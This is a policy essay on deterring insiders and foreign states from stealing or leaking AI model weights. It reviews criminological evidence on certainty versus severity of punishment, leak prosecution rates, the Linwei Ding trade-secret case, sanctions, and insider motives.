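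Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomized trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines. An imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive, even though the stay would have been short. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Jail was very likely for anyone who still refused to pay, so the trial shows what a modest but near-certain penalty can do. But the court already knew who owed the money, so nobody had to detect anything. The trial is therefore a closer parallel to a company defying a shutdown order than to an engineer secretly copying a file.

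Helland and Tabarrok studied California's "three strikes" law, which set a minimum sentence of 25 years for a third serious or violent felony. They compared people with two strikes to people with one strike who had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offence. Arrest rates were about 20% lower in the group with two strikes. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, find the study very convincing despite Philip Cook's objection that the other group may have had better lawyers. A 20% fall is a real effect, but it took the threat of at least 25 years in prison to produce it. Helland and Tabarrok calculated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crimes would have, and that spending the same money on policing would prevent more crime. Zimring and colleagues estimated that the law cut felonies across the state by at most 2%.

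In Richmond, Virginia, a programme called Project Exile sent people with felony records who committed gun crimes to federal court, where sentences were much longer than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's homicide arrest rates for adults and juveniles, and compared its gun homicide rate with that of cities where the rate had previously followed a similar trend. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

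The other two studies use the age at which young people move from juvenile to adult courts. Punishment becomes much harsher on that birthday, but the person has hardly changed since the day before. Lee and McCrary followed individual arrest histories in Florida, measuring age in days or weeks. Offending fell very slightly at 18, and the drop could easily have been chance. An early version of their study, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, concludes that potential offenders are extremely impatient, short-sighted or both.

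Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young American men. When they reached the age at which courts would treat them as adults, their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing change in the offending they reported. The rise was modest and smaller than the actual increase in risk, so the study tests a fairly weak perceived threat.

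Nagin concludes that making a short sentence a little longer can deter crime, while adding years to a long one has little or no effect. The evidence on short sentences is thinner, since it comes mainly from a trial about paying fines.

### Police and the chance of being caught

The evidence on certainty comes mostly from changes in policing. In a randomized experiment, Sherman and Weisburd had police roughly double their patrols at some high-crime spots and compared these with similar spots. Calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. Braga reviewed nine evaluations of such patrols and found significant reductions in crime in seven. Offenders did not simply move to nearby streets, and in some cases crime fell there too.

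Washington's terrorism alert level rose four times between March 2002 and July 2003 for reasons unrelated to local crime, which made it possible to test the effect of extra police. Police presence around the National Mall reportedly grew by half during the alerts, and Klick and Tabarrok found that crime fell. Durlauf and Nagin warn against assuming that a permanent increase would work as well, because criminals may have waited for the alerts to end. In Cincinnati, police made fewer arrests for minor offences after a riot in 2001, and crime rose substantially.

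Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reach a similar conclusion in *Criminal Deterrence*, a review concentrating on the previous 20 years of economic research. They find considerable evidence that crime responds to police and to attractive legal jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

The deterrent effect of police depends on what they do as well as how many there are. Nagin attributes most of it to their visible presence, which he calls their role as sentinels. For example, a burglar who sees a patrol car might decide not to break in. The evidence that arresting people after a crime deters others is limited. Faster responses to emergency calls have not made arrests more likely, perhaps because most calls come well after the offender has gone.

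An AI company's closest equivalent to a sentinel is probably a control that an engineer meets before she copies anything, such as a second person's approval or a warning that the system records every download. A forensic team that traces a leak a month later is more like a detective. The policing research supports visible controls more strongly than later investigation.

It also leads Nagin to a narrower claim than the familiar one that certainty deters more than severity. He argues that the more effective deterrent is "the certainty of apprehension" rather than the severity of the legal consequence that follows. Hardly any studies cover the later stages of charging, conviction and the choice between prison and a milder sentence. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, goes a little further in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), stating that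 there is no evidence that making conviction or imprisonment more likely strengthens deterrence. That is mainly because there is little research. A mandatory prison term for leaking weights might deter some people, but the policing studies give no reason to expect that it would.

### The case for severity

Mendes and McDonald argue in *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package* that severity matters because being caught deters nobody if nothing unpleasant follows. The expected penalty is the chance of arrest multiplied by the chance of conviction and the sentence, so it is zero if any of the three is zero.

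That is a good argument for having a penalty but a poor one for raising a ten-year maximum to 20, since ten years is already far from zero. It also leaves out informal sanctions, which an engineer can suffer even if no court sentences her.

Some studies do find that longer sentences deter crime. Kessler and Levitt examined Proposition 8, a 1982 California measure that lengthened sentences for repeat offenders. These offenders would have gone to prison anyway, so any fall in crime before the added years began had to come from deterrence. Kessler and Levitt estimated a 4% fall in the first year, growing to 20% after five to seven years, when incapacitation was also contributing. But they used data only from every other year. Webster, Doob and Zimring added the missing years and found that crime had started falling before the measure passed and continued falling at the same rate afterwards.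 Levitt replied to the criticism, but the result now looks like weak evidence for deterrence.

Better evidence comes from Italy, where a mass pardon in the summer of 2006 released more than 20,000 prisoners who had less than three years left to serve. Anyone convicted of another serious crime would have to serve the remaining time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime because they had entered prison on different dates. Mastrobuoni and Rivers followed the former prisoners for 17 months and estimated how much they discounted the future from how reoffending fell as expected sentences grew longer. Severity mattered to these people, who knew exactly what they risked, but most of the deterrence came from the first few years of a sentence, which fits Nagin's conclusion.

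Null results can also be misleading when a tougher law fails to produce tougher punishment. Loftin, McDowall and colleagues studied several laws that added prison time for using a gun and mostly found no deterrent effect. Durlauf and Nagin point out that these laws had not lengthened the sentences courts imposed, so offenders may have had nothing new to fear. This makes the studies weaker evidence that severity doesn't deter, but it also counts against relying on a high statutory maximum, which changes little if judges keep imposing the same sentences.

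The econometric objection is that many statistical models add the separate effects of arrests, convictions and sentence length, whereas Becker's theory multiplies them. Mendes and McDonald surveyed 39 analyses from 33 studies. Almost none of the additive models showed an effect of severity, but 15 of the 24 multiplicative ones did. They also reanalysed 1970 data from about 30 states using a multiplicative model, and found that longer sentences were associated with less robbery and burglary, but not less larceny. *Certainty, Severity, and their Relative Deterrent Effects* goes further, suggesting that the greater weight of certainty may itself result from how researchers set up their models.

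This is a fair criticism of many older studies, but correcting the formula doesn't solve their main problem. Mendes and McDonald's data still come from comparisons between states, where crime may affect punishment as well as the reverse. The Florida study needs neither formula because it looks for a drop in offending at a birthday, and the patrol experiments don't need one either. The critics have a stronger case for doubting any precise ranking, since none of these studies varied the chance of arrest and the length of the sentence separately for the same people. The case for certainty rests on comparing results from different places and different kinds of offender.

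If the critics are right that certainty and severity multiply, detection becomes more important to anyone who favours long sentences. Ignoring discounting, ten extra years add 0.2 years to the expected sentence when the chance of punishment is 2%, and five years when it is 50%.

### Would engineers and executives respond differently?

None of the five studies looked at well-paid professionals. Two followed people around their eighteenth birthdays, two examined people with felony records, and one examined people who owed money to a court. Skilled engineers and executives are likely to differ from all of these groups in patience, which greatly affects how much long prison sentences deter.

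Mastrobuoni and Rivers measured patience as an annual discount factor, the share of its value that a cost keeps when it moves a year into the future. The average for the released Italian prisoners was 0.74, so a year in prison counted for about three-quarters as much as the year before it. Among those with at least 13 years of education the factor was 0.89, and it rose to 0.99 when the researchers left out people who had been to vocational school. The effect of a longer sentence changes accordingly:

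| Released prisoners | Discount factor | Weight of 20 years compared with 5 | Weight of 20 years compared with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
| At least 13 years of education | 0.89 | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
| Same, without vocational school | 0.99 | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |

For the most patient group, a proportional increase in severity deters nearly as much as the same increase in certainty, as in Becker's basic model. Doubling a ten-year sentence almost doubles its weight for them, whereas for the average prisoner it adds only 5%. This is the best available reason to think long sentences would deter engineers more than burglars. But the group makes up less than 2% of the sample, and all of its members had already committed a crime serious enough for prison, so the most patient and cautious graduates may be missing from the data.

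Becker gives another reason to expect senior engineers to respond more strongly to longer sentences. They could earn more outside prison than someone without a job, so they would lose more with each year inside. But high earners' informal losses, such as the end of a career, make a longer sentence a smaller proportional increase in the total penalty, and discounting makes the increase smaller still. Suppose an engineer counts the end of her career as equal to four years in prison and, if caught, has an even chance of a ten-year sentence. If her annual discount factor is 0.99, doubling the sentence to twenty years raises her expected penalty by about 49%. At 0.89, the increase is only 14%. Doubling her chance of being caught doubles the expected penalty in both cases, so greater patience narrows the gap between the effects of certainty and severity but doesn't close it.

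Weighing the risk of punishment also requires information. A company can ask its lawyers what a new statute threatens, but an engineer acting alone may know no more about the maximum sentence than most of the public, and will know even less about the chance of being caught. Tyler notes that being punished shapes people's later estimates of the risk. A professional who has never broken the law has no such experience, and there are few publicized cases to learn from. A few early prosecutions might therefore change engineers' expectations more than another burglary conviction changes burglars', though nobody has tested this on leaks of model weights.

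The pattern of offending also differs. Stigler (1974, first published 1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, points out that the risk of conviction accumulates with each offence. If every burglary carries a 10% chance of conviction, a burglar who commits ten has a 65% chance of being convicted at least once. Stigler argued that this gives offenders a strong incentive to make rare attempts at very large sums. Copying a frontier model's weights is about as large a single theft as an employee could commit, and she need do it only once, so the authorities get one chance to catch her, compared with many for a persistent burglar. An unapproved deployment is easier to catch, because every day it continues gives an inspector or a whistleblower another opportunity.

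Harsher penalties probably deter these offenders more than the street-crime studies imply, especially executives who take legal advice before they act. But a higher chance of being caught should deter them more than a proportionally longer sentence. That prediction assumes that offenders weigh the personal consequences, which an engineer leaking on principle may not do in the usual way.

### When small and large offences carry the same penalty

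Severe penalties can also encourage people who have already broken the law to do something worse. Stigler observed that if a thief will lose his hand for taking $5, he might as well take $5,000. And if the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker faces no further punishment for murder. *Marginal deterrence* is the deterrent effect of the additional penalty for doing additional harm. To preserve it, the expected penalty has to rise as the offence gets worse.

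An engineer who has copied a model's weights to a private drive and is considering posting them online may not have harmed anyone yet, and she could still delete the file. But federal trade-secret law sets the same ten-year maximum for copying a secret and for uploading it, so if she expects to receive the maximum anyway, the law gives her little reason to stop. A similar problem could arise under the Sanders–Casar bill, which threatens companies with a ban on doing business. Once managers believe their company has already earned the ban, the threat no longer discourages them from deploying the system they built.

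Equal maximum sentences don't always mean equal expected penalties. A judge can still give two years for copying and nine for publication. Stigler adds that the state pursues larger crimes more tenaciously, which raises the chance of punishment. If that chance is 30% for copying and 60% for publication, a ten-year sentence for each gives expected sentences of three and six years. The risk that someone who has copied a model will go on to publish it becomes serious when a high mandatory minimum leaves judges little room to distinguish between the two crimes, or when the offender thinks publication wouldn't make capture more likely.

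Some of the proposed fines do more to deter a company already in breach from going further. A daily fine keeps rising while an unapproved model stays in use, and the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum fine is ten times higher for defying an emergency order than for an ordinary violation. The equivalent for someone holding stolen weights would be a much lower sentence if they returned or deleted the weights before anyone else had a copy.

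## How likely a leaker is to be caught, charged and convicted

Before a leaker can be caught, somebody has to notice the leak and investigators have to work out who was behind it. A leaker who is then charged and convicted may still flee or be pardoned before serving the sentence. There are too few AI cases to measure the chance of reaching each stage directly, so the figures below are invented. Each is the chance that someone who has reached one stage will reach the next.

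| Stage | Insider who posts weights online | Insider who sells weights to a competitor | Foreign intelligence officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the leak | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Investigators identify the person | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Prosecutors bring a charge | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| A court convicts | 90% | 90% | 5% |
| The offender serves the sentence | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| All five | 19% | 20% | 0.25% |

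An insider who leaks a model publicly and one who sells it secretly run about the same overall risk, and each has a better than even chance of escaping at only one stage. Thousands of people see a public leak, but the person who posted it may be anonymous. A secret sale can go unnoticed for years, but once it is discovered, the evidence usually includes a buyer, a payment and an employee with a new job.

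Improving the weakest stage has the largest effect because it has the most room for improvement. Identifying 80% of the people who post weights online, instead of 40%, would raise their overall risk of conviction from 19% to 38%. Convicting every defendant would raise it only to 21%. Once investigators identify an insider, she will probably lose her job whatever prosecutors decide, so on these figures losing the job is about twice as likely as serving a sentence.

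### What happens to people who leak state secrets

The best records come from leaks of classified information in the United States. Like AI engineers who leak a model, most of these leakers had authorized access and knew they were breaking the rules. From 2005 to 2009, intelligence agencies reported 183 leaks to the Justice Department, according to FBI figures in Steven Aftergood's *FBI Found 14 Intel Leak Suspects in Past 5 Years* (2010). The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, or about one for every 13 reported leaks. This ratio is rough because the FBI opened some investigations on its own initiative.

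Prosecutions were rarer still. By 2009, US agencies had referred 153 leak cases over four years and prosecutors had not won an indictment in any of them, as Sharon LaFraniere reported in *Math Behind Leak Crackdown* (2013).

Those counts include only leaks that an agency noticed and chose to report, so they overstate the chance of being caught. But they also cover only four years, so they miss slow cases. Prosecutors charged the former CIA officer Jeffrey Sterling in December 2010 over disclosures he had made to a reporter years earlier, and a jury convicted him in 2015. The Obama administration prosecuted more people for leaking to the press than all previous administrations combined, though the total was still fewer than a dozen.

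Referrals then rose much faster than prosecutions. Agencies reported an average of 39 leaks a year from 2009 to 2016, then 120 in 2017 and 88 in 2018, according to Aftergood's *Leaks of Classified Info Surge Under Trump* (2019). Only a handful of people faced charges in those two years.

Many leak cases stall because too many people saw the information. Before investigating, the Justice Department asks the agency a standard set of questions, including how widely it circulated the information and whether it would declassify the material for a trial. If hundreds of officials read the document, investigators may have no practical way to narrow the list of suspects. The agency may also prefer to drop the matter if a trial would reveal more than the leak did.

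The law professor David Pozen argues in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that these obstacles only partly explain why leakers are rarely punished. In his account, the government tolerates most leaks because it benefits from them. Officials often plant information in the press to test a policy or signal to another country, and a plant is more credible when readers cannot tell it from a real leak. If the government punished every unauthorized disclosure, readers would know that any story without a prosecution had official backing. Many disclosures fall between plants and leaks, with a senior official speaking on a vague understanding that nobody will object, so strict enforcement would catch some of the people in charge of it.

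That argument applies only partly to AI companies. A company may gain from a rumour about its next model's capabilities, and may not look very hard for the source, but it gains nothing comparable from losing the weights. It may still have a reason to keep quiet about the loss, because reporting a theft reveals to customers, investors and regulators that its security failed. The prospect of a trade-secret trial adds to that reason, since the defence can question whether the company took reasonable steps to protect the secret.

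Most people charged with a federal crime are convicted. About 90% of federal defendants pleaded guilty in the 2022 financial year and courts dismissed the cases of another 8%, according to John Gramlich of the Pew Research Center in *Fewer than 1% of federal criminal defendants were acquitted in 2022* (2023). The conviction rate is high partly because prosecutors avoid weak cases. The figures also suggest that most leakers who escape punishment are never charged.

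### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, is the most fully documented example of someone being caught, charged and convicted for an AI theft. He took designs for Google's specialized chips and for the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models, but not model weights.

In May 2022 Ding began copying internal documents into the Notes app on his laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those to a personal account. Prosecutors said this method helped him avoid immediate detection. By April 2023 he had taken more than two thousand pages, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. During the same period he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technologies.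 He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Google took about 19 months to lock Ding out of its network. It did so in late 2023, after learning that he had pitched his company to investors at a public event in China (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). Prosecutors said he had lied to an investigator about having Google documents on his computer and had asked a former intern to swipe his badge at Google's offices while Ding was in China. If he had been more discreet about the start-up, he might have kept the files without anyone looking for them.

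The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft, each with a maximum of ten years in prison, as Tucker (2024) reported in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage. The defence argued that the documents were not secret, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. It also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

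Judge Vince Chhabria set aside the seven espionage convictions on 20 August because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that he meant to give it the secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge let the theft convictions stand, though he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

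On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because Miller writes for a specialist legal news service, published within hours of the hearing and attributes the amount to the judge. Business Today was partly summarizing another outlet's report. Even the higher figure is a tenth of the maximum fine for a single count.

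Ding's prison term is also about a tenth of the ten-year maximum for one count of theft. The jury's verdict had exposed him to up to 175 years, and the seven surviving counts still carried a combined maximum of 70. The judge's low opinion of the theft and the lack of any proven link to a foreign state probably help explain the gap. Ding's sentence would give an engineer a better estimate of her likely punishment for a leak than the statute would. At the invented 19% overall risk from the table, a ten-year sentence has an expected length of almost two years, and Ding's sentence about ten weeks.

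Other trade-secret thieves have received heavier sentences. A former engineer who took technology for detecting missile launches was sentenced to 46 months in prison and fined $100,000, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*. Anthony Levandowski, who downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving the company, was sentenced in 2020 to 18 months in prison, after prosecutors dropped 32 of the 33 charges in return for a guilty plea. The Justice Department announced that the judge called it the biggest trade-secret crime he had ever seen and ordered more than $750,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he served any of his sentence.

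Whether a leaker is charged also depends on prosecutors' priorities at the time. In April 2025, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, an engineer who quietly takes secrets to an American start-up could be less likely to be charged, but prosecutors would find it hard to ignore a public leak of a dangerous model.

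Ding was sentenced four years and four months after he copied the first file. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing against his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

### Leaked models and a bugged conference room

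The best-known leaks of model weights have led to no public prosecutions. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, as James Vincent reported in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Meta asked hosting sites to remove copies, but the files were already circulating widely. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker.

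Mistral, a French developer, did find the source of its leak. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model to Hugging Face, and other users noticed that it behaved much like one of Mistral's unreleased models. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, as Carl Franzen reported in *Mistral CEO confirms 'leak' of new open source AI model* (2024). Mensch did not name the employee or announce legal action. He jokingly suggested on the model's page that the uploader consider crediting Mistral.

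In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders on certain conditions, so the leaks were breaches of trust by recipients, not break-ins. Both also happened when leading models were far less capable. A company that was not much bothered by the loss of an old model in 2024 might press for prosecution over a frontier model today. Still, an engineer looking for precedents would find that nobody went to prison for either of these well-known leaks.

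Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. On the day the company announced it in April 2026, a handful of people in a private Discord group gained access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was located, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from another company, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). They reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when journalists learned of it later that month.

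Anthropic said it was investigating. Press reports at the time did not identify anyone in the group or mention any arrests or dismissals. The group appears to have used the model on a contractor's system without copying its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had their own copy.

The case over the alleged bugging of OpenAI's conference room moved much faster. According to the Department of Justice, someone installed the recorder on about 28 September 2026, two days before staff found it. Security cameras had filmed an engineer near the room on several earlier dates, though he was not authorised to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him 11 days after the alleged installation, but the charge remains unproven. A court later kept him in custody after prosecutors argued that he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia",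 according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*.

Whoever left the recorder had to enter the building, and the room had cameras nearby. Copying a file leaves no physical object behind, so the speed of this arrest is a poor guide to how quickly investigators would find someone who leaked weights. Of these five AI cases, only Ding's has so far ended in a conviction.

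### Are weights easier to trace than documents?

Investigators can sometimes identify a leaker within days if few people handled the document. In 2017 the National Security Agency found that six employees or contractors had printed a secret report that a news site had obtained. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer, according to the FBI's affidavit. The FBI arrested her two days before the story appeared.

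In some ways a file of weights should be easier to trace than the text Ding took. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so monitoring software can pick up the unusually large transfer when someone copies them. Ding could move text through a notes app a few pages at a time, but that method wouldn't work for hundreds of billions of numbers. Most employees also don't need the file, because they can do their jobs by sending questions to a model on the company's servers. If a developer restricts the file to 30 people and logs each time one of them opens it, an investigation starts with 30 suspects, rather than the more than 160,000 that Google would have started with by the defence's account.

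Developers can also mark the weights themselves. Small changes to the weights barely affect how a model behaves, so a company can give each recipient a slightly different version and compare a leaked file with its records. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark of some kind. Marking works less well if everyone inside the company uses the same copy, or if a thief alters the weights by training the model further. It also identifies only the recipient of the copy, who may have been hacked.

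In other ways, leaked weights are harder to trace than leaked documents. A person who leaks a document usually has to deal with a journalist, and those contacts left the trail that led to Winner. Someone with a file of weights can post it anonymously without contacting anyone. A document's contents may also narrow the suspects to people who attended the meeting or worked on the project it discusses, whereas the weights are the same whoever takes them.

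Wide sharing makes a leaker harder to catch. Anthropic had limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but the security executive David Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. They could use the model but presumably could not download it. If the companies had received the weights, investigators would have had to examine the staff and systems of each one after a leak.

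Theft may be hardest to notice when the thief runs the stolen model on private computers and never publishes it, because the owner then has nothing to find. Commercial thieves tend to be discovered eventually because they have to sell something. Ding exposed himself by looking for investors. Levandowski's former employer grew more suspicious when a supplier mistakenly copied it on an email showing a rival's circuit board that resembled its own. An intelligence agency is harder to discover in these ways because it doesn't need to sell a product or attract investors.

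### Thieves whom no court can reach

Even identifying a suspect with confidence achieves little if they are in a country that will not extradite them. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of its citizens. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers by name with hacking American companies, but none of them has appeared in an American court.

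An indictment can still restrict where a suspect travels. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who tried to obtain aircraft-engine secrets, went to Belgium in 2018 to meet a source. Belgian police arrested him, and he was extradited to the United States, where a court sentenced him to 20 years in 2022. He went home two years later in a prisoner exchange, after serving about a third of his sentence. Such officers can therefore face trial, but Xu had to leave China before he could be arrested.

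Authorities can usually arrest insiders because they live near the company. Ding was in California when the FBI came for him, although his start-up was in Shanghai. But an employee who plans to leave the country may only need to avoid suspicion until the flight takes off. A foreign buyer who never travels faces almost no risk of prison, however long the maximum sentence is. In that case, penalties can only work by deterring the insider whose help the buyer needs, and they don't deter a state that can break in from outside.

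### Sanctions as an alternative

Some lawyers and officials therefore favour punishing the organizations that profit from a theft. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* argues that lawsuits and prosecutions are often inadequate when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 provides for sanctions against foreign companies. If the government identifies a company as responsible for a significant theft of trade secrets, or as having benefited from one, the president must impose at least five measures from a list, according to the text on GovInfo.

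The government first used the act in February 2026, after an Australian, Peter Williams, stole eight tools for exploiting unknown software flaws from his employer, an American defence contractor. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) announced sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian broker that resells such tools to customers including the Russian government. Williams was within reach of the American courts and had pleaded guilty the previous autumn.

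The second use concerned Ding. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan. It also sanctioned MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions freeze any property the companies have under American jurisdiction and block most dealings with them. They also cut them off from American banks and investors, according to *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions.

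Two months earlier, the judge had found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government. The sanctions did not depend on that link or require proof before a jury. Unlike a prosecution of Ding alone, they also reached an investor, which might make others more reluctant to fund a company that boasts of a rival's technology.

The same features make sanctions less precise. The companies could not contest the evidence at a trial before the penalty took effect. The measures came almost three years after Google locked Ding out, and they will hurt only a company that needs American money, customers or banks. An intelligence agency needs none of these. Sanctions can also provoke retaliation. ABC News reported that China's commerce ministry called the October decision "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

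Security specialists nonetheless give high priority to deterring states. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research. The participants ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority, but it was not among their ten most cost-effective. The ranking is expert opinion and provides no evidence that sanctions or other threats would work.

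The closest thing to a test came in 2015, when the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over Chinese hacking of American companies. That September, President Xi Jinping agreed that neither country would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye, in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), found that break-ins by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also attributed it to China's military reforms and public exposure of the hackers. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, so any deterrent effect may have been short-lived.

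## Why insiders leak or steal, and which motives respond to threats

The effect of a penalty depends partly on why people offend. An engineer who wants to copy a model's weights and sell them would weigh the money against the risk of prison. One who believes the public should own the weights may hardly think about her own future, even if she faces the same risk.

Intelligence officers often sort spies' motives with the acronym MICE, for money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney 2014) traces the acronym to Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who defected to the United States in 1979. A longer list suits AI companies better: money, career advantage, grievance, divided loyalty, coercion, conviction, and carelessness or showing off.

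### Records of insiders who got caught

The longest record of motives comes from espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 people who spied or committed related offences. Researchers judged each person's strongest motive from press reports, court papers and books.

| Strongest motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
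|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Thrills | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Recognition | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Disgruntlement here means feeling betrayed, disappointed or resentful, usually about a job, and ingratiation means wanting to please somebody. "Divided loyalties" covers commitment to a cause as well as to another country, so it combines two motives that may respond differently to threats. Part of the growth in this category since 1990 comes from counting more kinds of offence, including leaks and illegal exports. Two-thirds of the most recent group had more than one motive, and for some people the only evidence of motive was what they said after their arrest.

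The main source on company insiders is the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. By 2011 its database held more than 550 insider crimes, including over 80 thefts of intellectual property (Software Engineering Institute, 2011). Of the 116 cases in an earlier breakdown, 54 involved sabotage, 44 fraud and 40 theft of intellectual property, with some cases falling into more than one category (Carnegie Mellon University, 2006).

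Both collections consist almost entirely of people who got caught. Insiders who spend their earnings are easier to notice, and 21% of Herbig's offenders displayed unexplained wealth while spying, so the collections may overstate how common money is as a motive. They also leave out people who were deterred by the threat of punishment. Suppose 100 employees are tempted to sell a secret and ten are tempted to publish one on principle, and the threat stops 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. A list of offenders would then contain ten sellers and eight publishers. The two motives would look about equally common, and the list would not show that the threat was much more effective against selling.

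### Money and career advantage

A person who steals for money comes closest to the calculating offender in Becker's model, and every part of the threat can affect the decision. On Herbig's figures, the reward is usually not worth the punishment. Of the Americans who began spying since 1990, 68% received no payment, and none is known to have made a million dollars. Only 4% avoided a prison sentence, although 42% were sentenced to between one and five years. Those who went ahead probably expected not to be caught.

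One of them, the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen, plainly knew the penalty. He was thinking of retiring and hoped for a well-paid consulting job, which a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo seemed to offer. A hidden FBI camera filmed Kuo putting a bundle of banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket in exchange for a classified report. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out, and Kuo promised only to take notes from the report. A longer sentence would have added little to Bergersen's fear of jail, but believing that he was likely to be caught might have stopped him.

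Insiders who steal to advance their careers expect a head start in a new job or their own company. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in one study of intellectual-property theft, about 65% of the insiders had already accepted a job with a competitor or started a business, and more than half took the material within about a month of leaving. Many stole despite having signed agreements on intellectual property.

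These thieves have a lot to lose even without legal punishment, because a new employer that learns of the theft may withdraw the job. But some of them don't think they are stealing, so a threat they believe applies only to thieves means little to them. A model by the Software Engineering Institute (2011) distinguishes the "entitled independent", who usually acts alone and feels a right to the work, from the "ambitious leader", who recruits others to help. The ambitious leader runs a larger risk, since each recruit might inform the company.

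According to TechTarget, about a third of insiders used the stolen material to get a new job and another third took it just in case. The second group should be fairly easy to deter, because they have no definite gain in mind. Reminding departing employees that the company has a record of their downloads might be enough.

### Grievance

An aggrieved insider wants the employer to suffer, so the harm a leak would do to the company is part of its appeal. Fear of punishment can still restrain such a person, but anger pushes them toward leaking and may make them spend less time thinking about the consequences.

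CERT and the US Secret Service studied 49 incidents of computer sabotage by insiders. PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported that most of the attackers were disgruntled former employees, and that a negative event at work usually preceded the attack. About 80% had behaved unusually at work before the attack. At the time of the attack, 43% had authorized access, so most either used access that the company had failed to remove or found another way in.

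Sabotage differs from leaking, but other research on anger has similar findings. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* covers 53 publications. One of them, a 2015 survey by Lowry and colleagues, found that the certainty, severity and speed of sanctions had no significant influence on "reactive" computer abuse. Another, by Xu and colleagues in 2020, found that employees who felt angry were more likely to misuse computers and those who felt afraid were less likely to.

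### Loyalty, coercion and conviction

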